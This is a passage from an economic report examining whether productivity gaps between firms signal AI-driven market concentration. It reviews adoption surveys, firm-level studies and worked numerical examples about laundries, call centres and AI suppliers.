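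In American telecommunications equipment, the first effect was stronger. The telephone company AT&T had required customers to attach only its own equipment to its network, which extended its monopoly to manufacturing. Regulators and courts loosened this rule from the late 1960s, and in 1984 AT&T had to give up its regional phone companies, which could then buy equipment from anyone. Between 1972 and 1997, the 90-10 log gap in TFP among equipment factories rose from 0.68 to 0.93, or from a ratio of about 2.0 to 2.5. The distribution widened at both ends, but more at the top. The gap in manufacturing as a whole narrowed slightly over the same years.

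An analyst who treated that widening as a sign of concentration would have raised the alarm while a monopoly was breaking up.

Brown and colleagues found similar changes in six formerly communist economies: Russia, Ukraine, Georgia, Lithuania, Hungary and Romania. Under central planning, gaps in Russia, Ukraine and Hungary were about as wide as in the United States. Gaps widened in all six countries after market reforms, and widened faster where reform was faster.

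They also found that a wider gap predicted higher productivity growth later. This supports the indicator more directly than the American studies do, because the gap itself is the predictor. But rapid reforms might have caused both the wider gaps and the faster growth. The collapse of central planning is also a poor guide to how AI will affect established market economies.

### Why the top and the bottom need separate readings

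According to the OECD's 2024 report on sustainable productivity growth, a then-forthcoming study by Chiara Criscuolo and coauthors found that aggregate growth tended to be faster after the productivity gap between firms widened at the top, and slower after it widened at the bottom.

A chapter that Reinhard wrote with Criscuolo and two others in *Essays on Productivity Dynamics and Labour Market Outcomes* (2023) appears to present the same study. It uses official records on firms in about a dozen OECD countries from 2000 to 2018. For each industry and country, Reinhard and his co-authors measured the yearly change in two TFP gaps, one between the 95th percentile and the median and the other between the median and the 10th percentile. They then estimated how each change related to the industry's productivity growth one to five years later, controlling for earlier changes in the gaps and in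 growth.

When the top ratio widened by 1%, productivity growth was about 0.1 percentage points higher in each of the next five years. When the bottom ratio widened by 1%, growth was 0.2 points lower in the first year and 0.1 points lower in the second. When Reinhard combined the two into one gap between the 95th and 10th percentiles, he found no statistically significant link with later growth, because the effects offset each other. The 90-10 gap is therefore a poor choice for forecasting growth.

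The evidence about the top is weak. Reinhard reports it as significant at a 68% confidence level or better, while economists usually ask for 90% or 95%. The top ratio also widened by only about 1.5% between 2002 and 2015, as TFP rose by about 7.5% at the 95th percentile and 6% at the median. The bottom ratio widened by more than 4%. Reinhard calculates that this lowered productivity growth by about 0.12 percentage points a year, a little over a tenth of the slowdown in those countries.

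The link between the top gap and later growth came mostly from industries that use little software, data and other intangible capital. In industries that use a lot of it, where gaps have widened most, growth responded much less to a wider top gap. AI is most likely to change these industries, so a widening caused by AI may bring less growth than the average result suggests.

### Gains that stay hidden at first

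Investment in new methods can also delay or reverse the signal. In a 2021 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its work, train its staff and build its own software. This takes labour but produces nothing that statisticians count as output, so measured productivity falls or stagnates. Later, the firm benefits from what it built, and measured productivity rises steeply.

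The five laundries from the start of the report show how this affects the gap. Laundry A has 100 workers who each wash 60 tonnes a year, twice as much as each worker at laundry E. Suppose A takes 10 workers off washing for a year to build its AI scheduling system. Its output drops to 54 tonnes per worker, and the ratio of A's output per worker to E's falls from 2.0 to 1.8. The next year the 10 workers return, the system raises output by a quarter to 75 tonnes per worker, and the ratio rises to 2.5.

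The laundries' average output per worker falls and rises in the same years, from 45 tonnes to 43.8 and then 48. So the gap does not change before the industry's productivity does, and in the first year it moves in the wrong direction. If E had made the investment instead, its output would have fallen from 30 tonnes to 27 and the ratio would have risen to 2.2. That would look like a warning just as the weakest laundry was trying to catch up.

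The slower growth that Foster and colleagues found after a burst of start-ups may partly reflect this kind of hidden investment. It may also reflect real losses from failed experiments. To tell the two apart, an analyst could look at what firms spend on software, training and outside consultants while their productivity is falling. Failing firms will usually be cutting those budgets, while firms that are investing heavily will often recover.

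### Faster growth is not the same as concentration

All these studies use productivity growth as the outcome, so they help in judging whether a gap predicts innovation. Testing the gap as an early warning of power concentration requires a different outcome, such as the HHI, the market share of the largest firms, or how long the same firms stay on top. Foster, Cunningham, Brown and their colleagues do not test whether changes in the gap come before changes in any of these, and Reinhard leaves concentration, markups and the labour share to future research.

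Gort and Klepper's theory gives some reason to expect concentration to rise some time after the gap widens, because a shakeout leaves fewer, larger firms. But the delays were long and varied across the 46 new products they studied, such as electric shavers and windscreen wipers. If the same is true of AI, the delay could be anything from a couple of years to several decades, and some industries might never become concentrated.

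Reinhard's results offer a few clues about what happens inside the leading firms. After the top ratio widened by 1%:

- value added at the most productive tenth of firms rose relative to firms in the middle, and stayed higher;
- after five years, their capital was up by about 0.4% and their employment was down by about 0.1%;
- their average wages were up by 0.2–0.3%.

The leaders' wage bills therefore rose by only about 0.1–0.2%. Their value added probably rose by more, in which case workers got a smaller share of it. That would fit a wider gap at the top leading to a lower labour share. But the rise in value added is partly automatic, because the gap measures value added from given inputs. In industries that rely heavily on intangible capital, weak firms closing also contributed more to growth after gaps at the top widened. Leaders may have been driving out rivals, but healthy competition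 could equally explain this.

Other evidence shows the productivity gap and concentration moving together, so it cannot establish which came first. In the OECD's research on frontier firms, for example, the gap and the leaders' market share grew over the same years in computing services.

France is a mild counterexample. *News from the Frontier*, a Banque de France working paper on French firms from 1991 to 2016, found that the typical firm's labour share fell sharply from the mid-1990s until 2008 and then rose. It dates the increase in productivity dispersion to the 2000s. If those dates are right, the labour share started to fall before the gap widened.

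Researchers could run the missing test with a regression like this:

change in HHI over the next five years = b × (change in the top gap over the last five years) + c × (change in HHI over the last five years) + industry effect + period effect

If a regression of future concentration on the productivity gap and past concentration gave a clearly positive coefficient on the gap, the gap would help predict future concentration beyond what past concentration already predicts. Past concentration has to be included because concentration tends to keep rising where it is already rising. The Census Bureau publishes concentration figures for detailed American industries only every five years, so each industry would supply only a few observations, and a weak link could easily be missed. Adding the rate at which new firms enter would help to separate shakeouts after a burst of innovation from cases in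 which incumbents pull ahead and nobody challenges them.

Even if a regression on industry data showed that widening gaps come before changes in aggregate statistics, it could not show whether they also come before lasting power. That would take evidence that the same firms kept their lead for a decade or more and used it to influence public decisions.

### What American aggregates already show

By 2026, U.S. productivity growth had already risen, the change that a widening gap between firms was supposed to anticipate. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, up from about 1.2% a year between 2010 and 2019.

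Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to the productivity gain and found that the top contributors, which make up about 36% of the economy, accounted for the entire net increase. The combined contribution of the other industries was zero or less. The four largest contributors were retail, information, real estate, and professional, scientific and technical services, which had also led before the pandemic. Gains were spread more widely in the 2010s.

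This kind of concentration means that some industries are growing faster than others. It does not show whether one firm within retail or software is pulling ahead of its competitors, which is the kind the warning is about.

Fortune reported that by the second quarter of 2026 the labour share was at a record low and profit margins at a record high. Both are consistent with productive firms gaining market share and keeping most of the proceeds, but also with higher markups.

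How much AI has contributed to the productivity pickup is in dispute. The pickup began around when ChatGPT and similar tools appeared, and Çakır Melek and Miller found that an industry's productivity tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster for every ten percentage point increase in the share of its firms using AI. They note that fast-growing industries may instead be quicker to adopt AI.

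Differences in AI use explain only about 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national growth have changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use AI less. This fits Gregory Daco's view that the gains largely predate the AI boom, and the survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which most executives had seen no effect from AI.

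AI has probably added something to productivity growth since 2022 without being the main reason for it up to mid-2025. The data do not yet show the effect of the large improvements in AI since then. Çakır Melek and Miller describe the pattern they found as consistent with a technology that is still spreading, as computers were in the early years of the IT boom.

### How much lead time remains

Official figures can show little about whether gaps within industries widened before this pickup in productivity. They do not cover three of the four industries that contributed most, and the retail series ends five years before the pickup began.

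Publication delays can cancel the lead. In Foster and colleagues' sequence, the gap between firms widens about three years before growth speeds up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the 2021 manufacturing gaps in 2024, also about three years later, so an analyst relying on those figures would learn of the wider gap at roughly the time growth was picking up. The 2017 retail figures came out in 2025, eight years later.

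Reinhard's estimates are slightly more encouraging, because the extra growth after a wider gap at the top lasts five years. Someone who saw the data three years late could still expect two more years of it. But a 1% widening adds about 0.1 points a year, which is far too small to notice in one industry's figures.

Nobody has estimated how far widening gaps run ahead of rising concentration, so an analyst should not assume that they do. It would be safest to treat the official gap as a record of the past and to look for early warning in data that arrive sooner. A gap calculated from listed companies' accounts, which are published within months, could avoid most of the three-year delay in the official data, although it would leave out nearly all small firms and therefore most laggards. This matters less when measuring how far the leaders have pulled away from other large firms, which is the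 part of the gap closest to economic power.

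## Testing whether AI is widening the gaps now

To judge whether AI has widened the productivity gap between firms since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, an analyst has to estimate how wide the gap would have become without AI and attribute only the difference to AI. Researchers have made such comparisons for productivity and, less often, for market power, but no published study appears to have made one for the gap between firms.

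### Comparing firms by exposure

Nobody hands out AI to firms at random, so economists compare firms whose work AI could do with firms whose work it mostly could not. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, sets out a design of this kind for Canadian business records:

1. Give each occupation a score for how much of its work a language model could do. One common score counts a task fully if the model can do it alone, and half if the model would need extra software.
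2. Average the scores across each firm's payroll in 2019–2021. Staffing decisions from those years cannot be a response to ChatGPT.
3. Compare each firm's average productivity in 2023–2025 with its average in 2019–2022.
4. Check whether productivity rose more at the highly exposed firms than at other firms in the same industry.

Suppose claims clerks score 0.7 and site inspectors score 0.2. An insurer that spends 80% of its payroll on clerks and the rest on inspectors has an exposure of 0.60, and one that splits its payroll evenly has 0.45. If value added per worker rises by 9% at the first insurer and 6% at the second, the estimated effect of the extra exposure is 3 percentage points. This estimate, called a difference-in-differences, is valid only if value added per worker would have grown at the same rate at both insurers without AI.

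Comparing firms by exposure to AI is better than comparing them by actual use, because firms choose whether to use AI, and a well-run firm may both choose it and grow faster for other reasons. Agyekum tested the design on simulated data for 20,000 firms with a known AI effect and recovered that effect. There are no results for real Canadian firms yet.

To test the gap itself, an analyst could apply the same idea to industries:

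gap = b × (industry's exposure × after 2022) + industry effect + year effect

A positive b would mean that gaps widened more after 2022 in the industries where AI could do more of the work.

The main threat to this test is that gaps between firms were already widening faster in the exposed industries. Computer and data services are highly exposed to AI, and the OECD's frontier research found that the gap there was widening unusually fast before 2014. Suppose the log gap had been growing by 0.02 a year in exposed industries and 0.01 a year in the others, and then grew by 0.09 and 0.03 respectively between 2022 and 2025. The effect of AI would appear to be 0.06 in a simple comparison, but half of that would have happened if the old trends had continued.

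The usual check is to estimate the difference between exposed and other industries separately for each year. The estimates for years before 2022 should be close to zero. Agyekum found that with about 40 industries, a standard test of all the earlier years at once often gave false positives for diverging trends in simulated data, because that is too few industries to estimate how 28 separate estimates vary together. Testing one average slope for each exposure group is more reliable. The check should also cover several years before 2020, since the pandemic disturbed productivity in the years just before ChatGPT.

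### Productive firms tend to adopt first

Suppose AI has no effect on productivity, but firms that were already 20% more productive buy it first. A comparison of users and non-users would then show that users are 20% more productive.

There is good evidence that more productive firms are more likely to use AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked the financial accounts of listed American companies to records of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to large organisations. Companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to buy it, even among companies of similar size and capital in the same industry. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion*, found that firms using AI tend to be more productive, but that part of their advantage comes from their skills and technology.

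American factories are an exception. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI in 2021. Larger plants and plants with more structured management were more likely to use it. Analysts should therefore measure how strongly productivity predicts AI adoption in each sector, instead of assuming that it does.

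Selection distorts estimates of what AI does for a typical user, but it is also one of the ways in which AI could widen the gap. Roughly:

change in log gap = (share of top firms using AI × their gain) − (share of bottom firms using AI × their gain)

If half of the top firms and a fifth of the bottom firms use AI, and every user becomes 4% more productive, the productivity gap widens by about 0.012 log points. This increase disappears once the bottom firms adopt AI at the same rate, unless they gain less from it than the top firms did. The evidence therefore has to cover both which firms use AI and how much each group gains from it.

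### Who uses AI, and how much

Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Those firms employed 32% of workers. About 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

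These figures depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that until October 2025 the Census Bureau's regular survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and 10% said yes. From November the survey asked about AI use in any business function. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison in which the narrow question gave an adoption rate of 7% and the broad one 17%. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to nearly double in a few weeks.

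The OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. The gap in AI use between large and small firms grew over those two years, according to *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a briefing from the small-business association ICSB.

| Share of firms using AI | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Small firms | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23.4 | 34.6 |
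| Ratio | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The difference widened by 11 points while the ratio fell. Both changes are normal in the early years of a technology that large firms adopt first, so neither shows that small firms will stay behind permanently.

Spending on AI is much more uneven than access to it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 American finance executives from late 2025 and early 2026. Their firms expected to spend a median of $35,000 and a mean of $8.3 million on AI in 2026. Firm size explains much of that difference, and small firms that invested spent somewhat more per employee than large ones. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that 1% of hiring firms posted almost 90% of AI-related job advertisements in 2025. But the biggest employers post a large share of all advertisements,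 so this figure also overstates their lead.

In January 2026, the top 10% of OpenAI's business customers by usage generated 2.6 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) per user as the median firm. By June they generated 8.3 times as many, Capelouto (2026) reported in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* for the news site Semafor.

That ratio measures a gap in usage, and several things other than productivity could have changed it. OpenAI's business customers now use more tokens on Codex, its coding agent, than on ordinary ChatGPT. An agent that works on a programming task for an hour produces far more text than a chat does, so a few software-heavy firms switching to agents could account for much of the jump. The figure also counts tokens per user, so a firm where five programmers use Codex all day and everyone else uses nothing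 would rank near the top. A firm that relies on a rival's models may look like a laggard in OpenAI's data.

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist and a co-author of the study of listed companies, told Semafor that high token use does not necessarily mean high productivity. Chatterji called the return on AI spending "frankly difficult" to measure, and said that in earlier technological shifts, such as the internet, the laggards caught up once the gains were proven.

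In the study of listed companies, the top 5% of companies in each industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. Among buyers, however, larger companies used it less per employee. After controlling for other differences, Chatterji and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a buyer's revenue per employee and how heavily it used the product. An analyst therefore cannot treat the usage gap as a gap between frontier firms and laggards, because the heaviest users are not reliably the most productive firms.

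### What users have gained so far

Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on productivity. In France, more than two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, but the economic effects were limited, according to the Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026).

The finance executives in the American survey were more positive, estimating that AI had raised labour productivity at their firms by 1.8% on average in 2025. But when Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI, they got only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% elsewhere. The researchers think revenue lags behind real improvements. Executives may also overestimate the benefits of something they chose to buy.

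These gains came mostly with new products and better access to customers, and less with cost cutting. That makes them hard to interpret, because a firm that uses AI to win a rival's customers raises its own revenue per worker and lowers the rival's. This widens the gap between them, even though the industry may produce no more than before.

Differences in hiring could have a similar effect. Large firms in the survey expected AI to reduce their staff, while small firms expected to add some. If a large firm cuts 1% of its workers and a small one adds 1%, and neither changes its sales, the large firm's sales per worker rise by about 2% relative to the small firm's.

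The clearest sign of an uneven effect comes from Europe. In a 2026 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To deal with selection, they predicted each European firm's AI use from the adoption rate among similar American firms, rather than relying on the firm's own decision to use AI. The American rate should reflect how useful AI is for that kind of business, not how well the European firm is run.

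They estimated that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in medium-sized and large firms and no loss of jobs. But the estimate may include some of the benefits of cloud computing and other software, because the kinds of firm that adopted AI early in America probably also adopted those technologies early, in both America and Europe.

If the 4% is right, AI could have raised average productivity at large firms by roughly 2% relative to small ones by 2025, or 0.02 in logs, since about half of large firms were using AI and small firms gained almost nothing. Before generative AI, the 90-10 gap in national records from 16 countries grew by roughly 0.1 over about a decade. The comparison is loose because large firms are not always the productive ones, but it suggests that AI's effect matters and would be hard to see in a single industry.

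The two surveys disagree about where the gain comes from. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute it to more capital per worker, while Baslandze and colleagues find that revenue TFP explains most of it and extra capital explains little. This affects the choice of indicator because, if Aldasoro and colleagues are right, the effect should appear in the labour productivity gap and hardly at all in the TFP gap.

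**Losses before gains.** McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, matched Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with almost a decade of data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

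When they instead compared plants whose AI use depended on whether staff had the right expertise, the estimated loss rose to about 44%. They interpret this as the effect on plants that were only just able to adopt AI, and do not apply it to digitally advanced firms. Even for those plants, a loss of that size is hard to believe, and expertise probably affects productivity in ways other than through AI use, so the smaller estimate is a safer guide.

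Among surviving businesses, early adopters then grew faster. At younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Most of the losses were at older plants. McElheran and colleagues attributed about half of these losses to the plants dropping management practices that had worked well.

Such losses can at first narrow or widen the gap, depending on which firms adopt AI, as in the example of the laundries' AI investment. The plants in this study used industrial systems that predate generative AI, and subscribing to a chatbot probably causes less disruption than rebuilding a production line.

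Large listed companies show a similar dip in profits. Yu and colleagues used a language model to score the annual reports of S&P 500 companies for how deeply they had integrated AI. By 2025, 11% had made it a core part of their business and another 10% used it in production, and two-thirds of these were technology companies. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling and then rising, as companies moved from no AI to deep use, but AI integration had no significant link with revenue per employee. These are correlations, and annual reports are partly written to impress investors. If the correlations reflect an effect of AI, the official measure of output per hour could miss it, because a company can earn more profit on each pound of sales without selling more per worker.

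**More code, but few extra products.** Software is the industry where AI tools have advanced furthest, and it shows that a large difference in AI use can lead to only a small difference in output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. It also ran the comparison on coding tools without AI, to check that the method did not find effects where none should exist.

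Developers using all three generations of AI tools, including autonomous agents, wrote 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more finished releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in releases to bottlenecks, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and approve it, and AI output is a poor substitute for that work. Across four large app stores, the supply of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

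As a crude estimate for OpenAI's usage gap, if output responded to tokens as releases responded to lines of code, a firm with 2.6 times the median firm's usage would produce about 9% more than the median firm, and a firm with 8.3 times the usage would produce about 21% more. The output gap would therefore have grown much less than the usage gap, which tripled. The true figures could be quite different, since tokens are not lines of code, most firms do not mainly produce software, and better agents may remove some of the bottlenecks.

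Most of the surveys date from late 2025 and early 2026, before OpenAI's customers shifted most of their usage to agents. They describe the effect of older tools on firms that had mostly just bought subscriptions, and the effect could be larger now.

### Buying AI and building it

A firm that rents the same AI as its rivals is unlikely to keep a lead over them for long. The best evidence for this comes from a French government survey that asked about 9,000 firms whether they used AI in 2018 and whether they had bought it or built it themselves. Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, call the two groups buyers and developers. Developers include firms that built AI only for their own use.

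Calvino and Fontanelli found that firms that used AI were more productive than firms that did not. Once they controlled for each firm's past productivity, digital tools, IT skills and broadband speed, AI users as a whole no longer had an advantage. This suggests that firms that were already productive had adopted AI, but that it had not made them more productive. Firms that built their own AI systems remained more productive even with these controls, which fits the idea that intangible capital widens gaps.

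But the data predate generative AI, and firms able to build AI in 2018 probably had unusual talent that a survey would not record. The distinction between buying and building AI has also become less clear. Castellacci describes how the accounting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of records from its own past projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's archive, so an analyst who counts KPMG as merely a buyer would underestimate how long any lead it gains could last.

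### Market share and markups

The evidence that using AI increases market power is weaker. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) used several firm-level datasets and found no significant rise in market power at firms that adopted non-generative AI. Markups grew faster at firms that patented AI inventions, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is often the product. Sales also tended to be more concentrated in industries where a few firms dominated AI innovation. The markup estimates have the problems described earlier, and firms with rising markups may patent more because they have more money to spend.

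The OECD has only descriptive evidence on generative AI, which points to opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed in their Banque de France study did not expect AI to lower their selling prices significantly, which is a small clue. If AI cuts these firms' costs, their markups will rise unless competition forces them to cut prices more than they expect.

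American firms that invested in AI before ChatGPT grew faster than others, according to a 2024 article by Tania Babina and her co-authors, who measured investment by counting employees with AI skills. The growth came mainly from new products and was strongest among larger firms. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. Yet Calvino and Fontanelli note that an earlier version of the study found no effect on sales per worker or TFP. So the biggest firms gained market share without first becoming more productive than their rivals, and a productivity gap would have given no warning. This conflicts with the second link in the argument for the indicator, which depends on a productivity lead coming first.

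Evidence from China is similar. In a 2024 working paper, Lu, Phillips and Yang compared how cheap cloud computing and AI affected Chinese industries. Cloud computing, which lets a small firm rent computers instead of buying them, brought more entry and lower concentration. AI had no effect on entry, made larger firms less likely to close and raised concentration. Generative AI rented over the internet is more like cloud computing than the AI these firms adopted, so the result may not apply to it.

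### Why weaker workers can catch up while weaker firms fall behind

Some of the best-known studies of generative AI found that it narrows productivity gaps, but these were gaps between workers, not firms. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at one company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about twice that, while the best agents gained little in speed and lost a little in quality. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents to everyone else.

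Other studies found the opposite. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. The results probably differ because a novice can send a customer a suggested reply almost unchanged, while someone has to judge whether suggested code is any good.

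Even where AI helps the weakest workers most, its effect on the gap between firms depends on which firms use it. Suppose call centres North and South each have 100 agents. Experienced agents resolve 3 problems an hour and novices resolve 2. North has 60 experienced agents and South has 20. AI raises novices' output by 30% and leaves experienced agents' output unchanged. North's lead in problems resolved per hour is 18% without AI, 6% if both centres use it, and 29% if only North does.

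| Problems resolved per agent per hour | North | South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| Both use AI | 2.84 | 2.68 | 1.06 |
| Only North uses AI | 2.84 | 2.20 | 1.29 |

If both call centres use AI, the productivity gap between them narrows, because South has more novices, who gain more from AI than experienced agents do. If only North uses it, the gap between the centres widens, even though the gap between North's novices and experienced agents shrinks. The second case is more likely for now, because adoption data show that larger and more productive firms have usually adopted AI first.

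Two other things can keep worker-level gains from narrowing the gap between firms. First, the assistant that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors studied spread good habits within one company. If each company trains its own assistant, the company with the best support agents gets the best one. Second, much of the gap between firms comes from management, technology and prices, which a tool for individual workers may not change.

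An experiment by Nicholas Otis and colleagues is closer to the question, because its subjects ran whole businesses. They gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to sales and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with the adviser, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, which widened the ratio between the two groups' performance by about a quarter. The weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems, where general advice was less useful.

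This is the best evidence that AI can widen gaps between businesses even when they all get the same tool. But it comes from very small firms in one country and from an early model. With better advice, the weaker entrepreneurs might have gained too.

### Whether anyone has measured the gap itself

None of these studies tested whether AI had widened the 90-10 gap or any similar measure for a whole industry. Most estimate the average effect on firms that use AI. An average can rise while the gap widens, narrows or stays the same.

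The nearest result for established firms concerns year-to-year changes in each firm's productivity. Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics*, used the same French survey as Calvino and Fontanelli. They matched AI users with non-users of similar size, age, productivity, industry and digitalisation. Users' productivity growth was 6–10% more volatile. The difference was absent before firms could have adopted AI, which makes selection a less likely explanation. Among AI users, only firms that bought AI had the extra volatility, and it was smaller where they employed more IT specialists.

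Larger swings in individual firms' productivity should eventually widen the gap between firms. If firms return to normal after good and bad years as quickly as before, the spread across firms grows in proportion to the swings. Swings 8% larger would raise a log gap from 0.95 to about 1.03 if every firm were affected, although few French firms used AI in 2018. This wider gap would be weak evidence of concentration unless the same firms stayed on top.

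A direct test needs data on the gap from both before and after 2022. The official American series for manufacturing so far shows only the earlier trend. Even once it includes later years, its 86 industries may be too few to detect an effect of AI. Suppose that ordinary events alone give three-year changes in an industry's log gap a standard deviation of 0.08, and that half of the industries are highly exposed to AI. The average changes in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.05 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had widened the gap by only 0.02 more in the exposed half, they would need around 500 industries for the same chance.

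Researchers could reach that number by pooling industries from several countries, using national records like those in the OECD's 16-country study. They should start with service industries, because office work is more exposed to generative AI than factory work. They would also need to record what firms use AI for, since cutting costs and winning customers from rivals can look the same in sales data. Castellacci found that only four of 44 recent firm-level studies had recorded this.

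## How AI can concentrate power while measured gaps stay flat or shrink

Even a study covering hundreds of industries could miss some ways AI might concentrate power. Weak firms might close, leaving survivors with more similar productivity. The main winner might be an AI supplier in a different industry from its customers, or a company that fits no single industry. A laboratory might keep its best system to itself. In each case the measured productivity gap could stay flat or shrink, and an analyst could wrongly find that reassuring.

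### When the weakest firms close

Suppose five firms produce £10, £20, £30, £40 and £100 of output per hour and have 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50% of the market. The leader is 10 times as productive as the weakest firm, and the HHI is 3,250. Then the two weakest firms close and the leader takes over their sales, which raises its share to 65%. The leader is now 3.3 times as productive as the weakest remaining firm, but the HHI has risen to 4,850.

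The gap between the leader and the median firm narrows too, from a ratio of 3.3 to 2.5, because the median firm is now the one that produces £40. So watching only the top of the distribution doesn't help here, though it works better in several of the earlier cases. Output per hour in the whole industry rises from £40 to about £61, so national productivity figures would look healthy.

If the two weakest firms had instead caught up and reached £30 an hour, the ratio would also have fallen to 3.3, but no firm would have closed. An analyst with data on individual firms can tell the two cases apart by keeping the closed firms in the calculation at their last recorded productivity. The ratio then stays at 10 if closures caused the narrowing.

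When weak firms close, the measured gap can narrow, but the widening that came before still serves as a warning if someone measured it. In the laundry example, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 2.5 before it fell to 1.9. But the official American figures for retail cover only every fifth year. A chain could pull ahead and drive out its weakest rivals between two readings, and the series would show only a narrowing.

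No published study appears to have measured whether AI is driving laggards out of business. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) gives reasons to expect the opposite. AI can do work that once required a large skilled staff, so firms can compete at a smaller size. Small firms can also use design and communication tools that only big ones could once afford. The OECD adds that many small firms may struggle to pay for AI and integrate it, and it treats its examples, many from press reports, as illustrations. The closest evidence that AI drives laggards out is the Chinese study by Lu, Phillips and Yang, in which AI made larger firms less likely to close and raised concentration.

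### When every firm rents the same AI

Suppose the five laundries from the earlier example, with 100 workers each, all rent the same AI system. It lets every worker wash 10 more tonnes a year, and customers buy the extra linen at the old price of £1,000 a tonne. Energy and detergent cost £180 a tonne, so each worker brings in an extra £8,200 a year after those costs. The supplier first charges £2,000 per worker. Once the laundries have rebuilt their schedules around the system, the supplier raises the fee to £8,000.

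| | Before AI | Fee of £2,000 | Fee of £8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes per worker, A | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Tonnes per worker, E | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Ratio of A to E, tonnes | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Value added per worker, A | £49,200 | £55,400 | £49,400 |
| Value added per worker, E | £24,600 | £30,800 | £24,800 |
| Ratio of A to E, value added | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Supplier's yearly income from the five | £0 | £1 million | £4 million |

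At the higher fee, the supplier collects £4 million of the £4.1 million its system adds each year. The gap in tonnes has narrowed and the gap in value added is back where it started, so neither measure gives a warning. But the supplier, which belongs to another industry, can now decide which laundries get the system and on what terms.

The supplier can only do this if the laundries have no good alternative. If a rival offered an equally good system for £2,000 a year and switching cost the equivalent of £1,000 a year, the first supplier could not charge much more than £3,000. How much AI suppliers can charge therefore depends on how much competition they face, which differs between chips, cloud computing and models.

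### Chips and computing power

The evidence for this worry is strongest for chips. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. In November 2026 it supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers all AI computing power, including chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Even a 60% share alone adds 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration.

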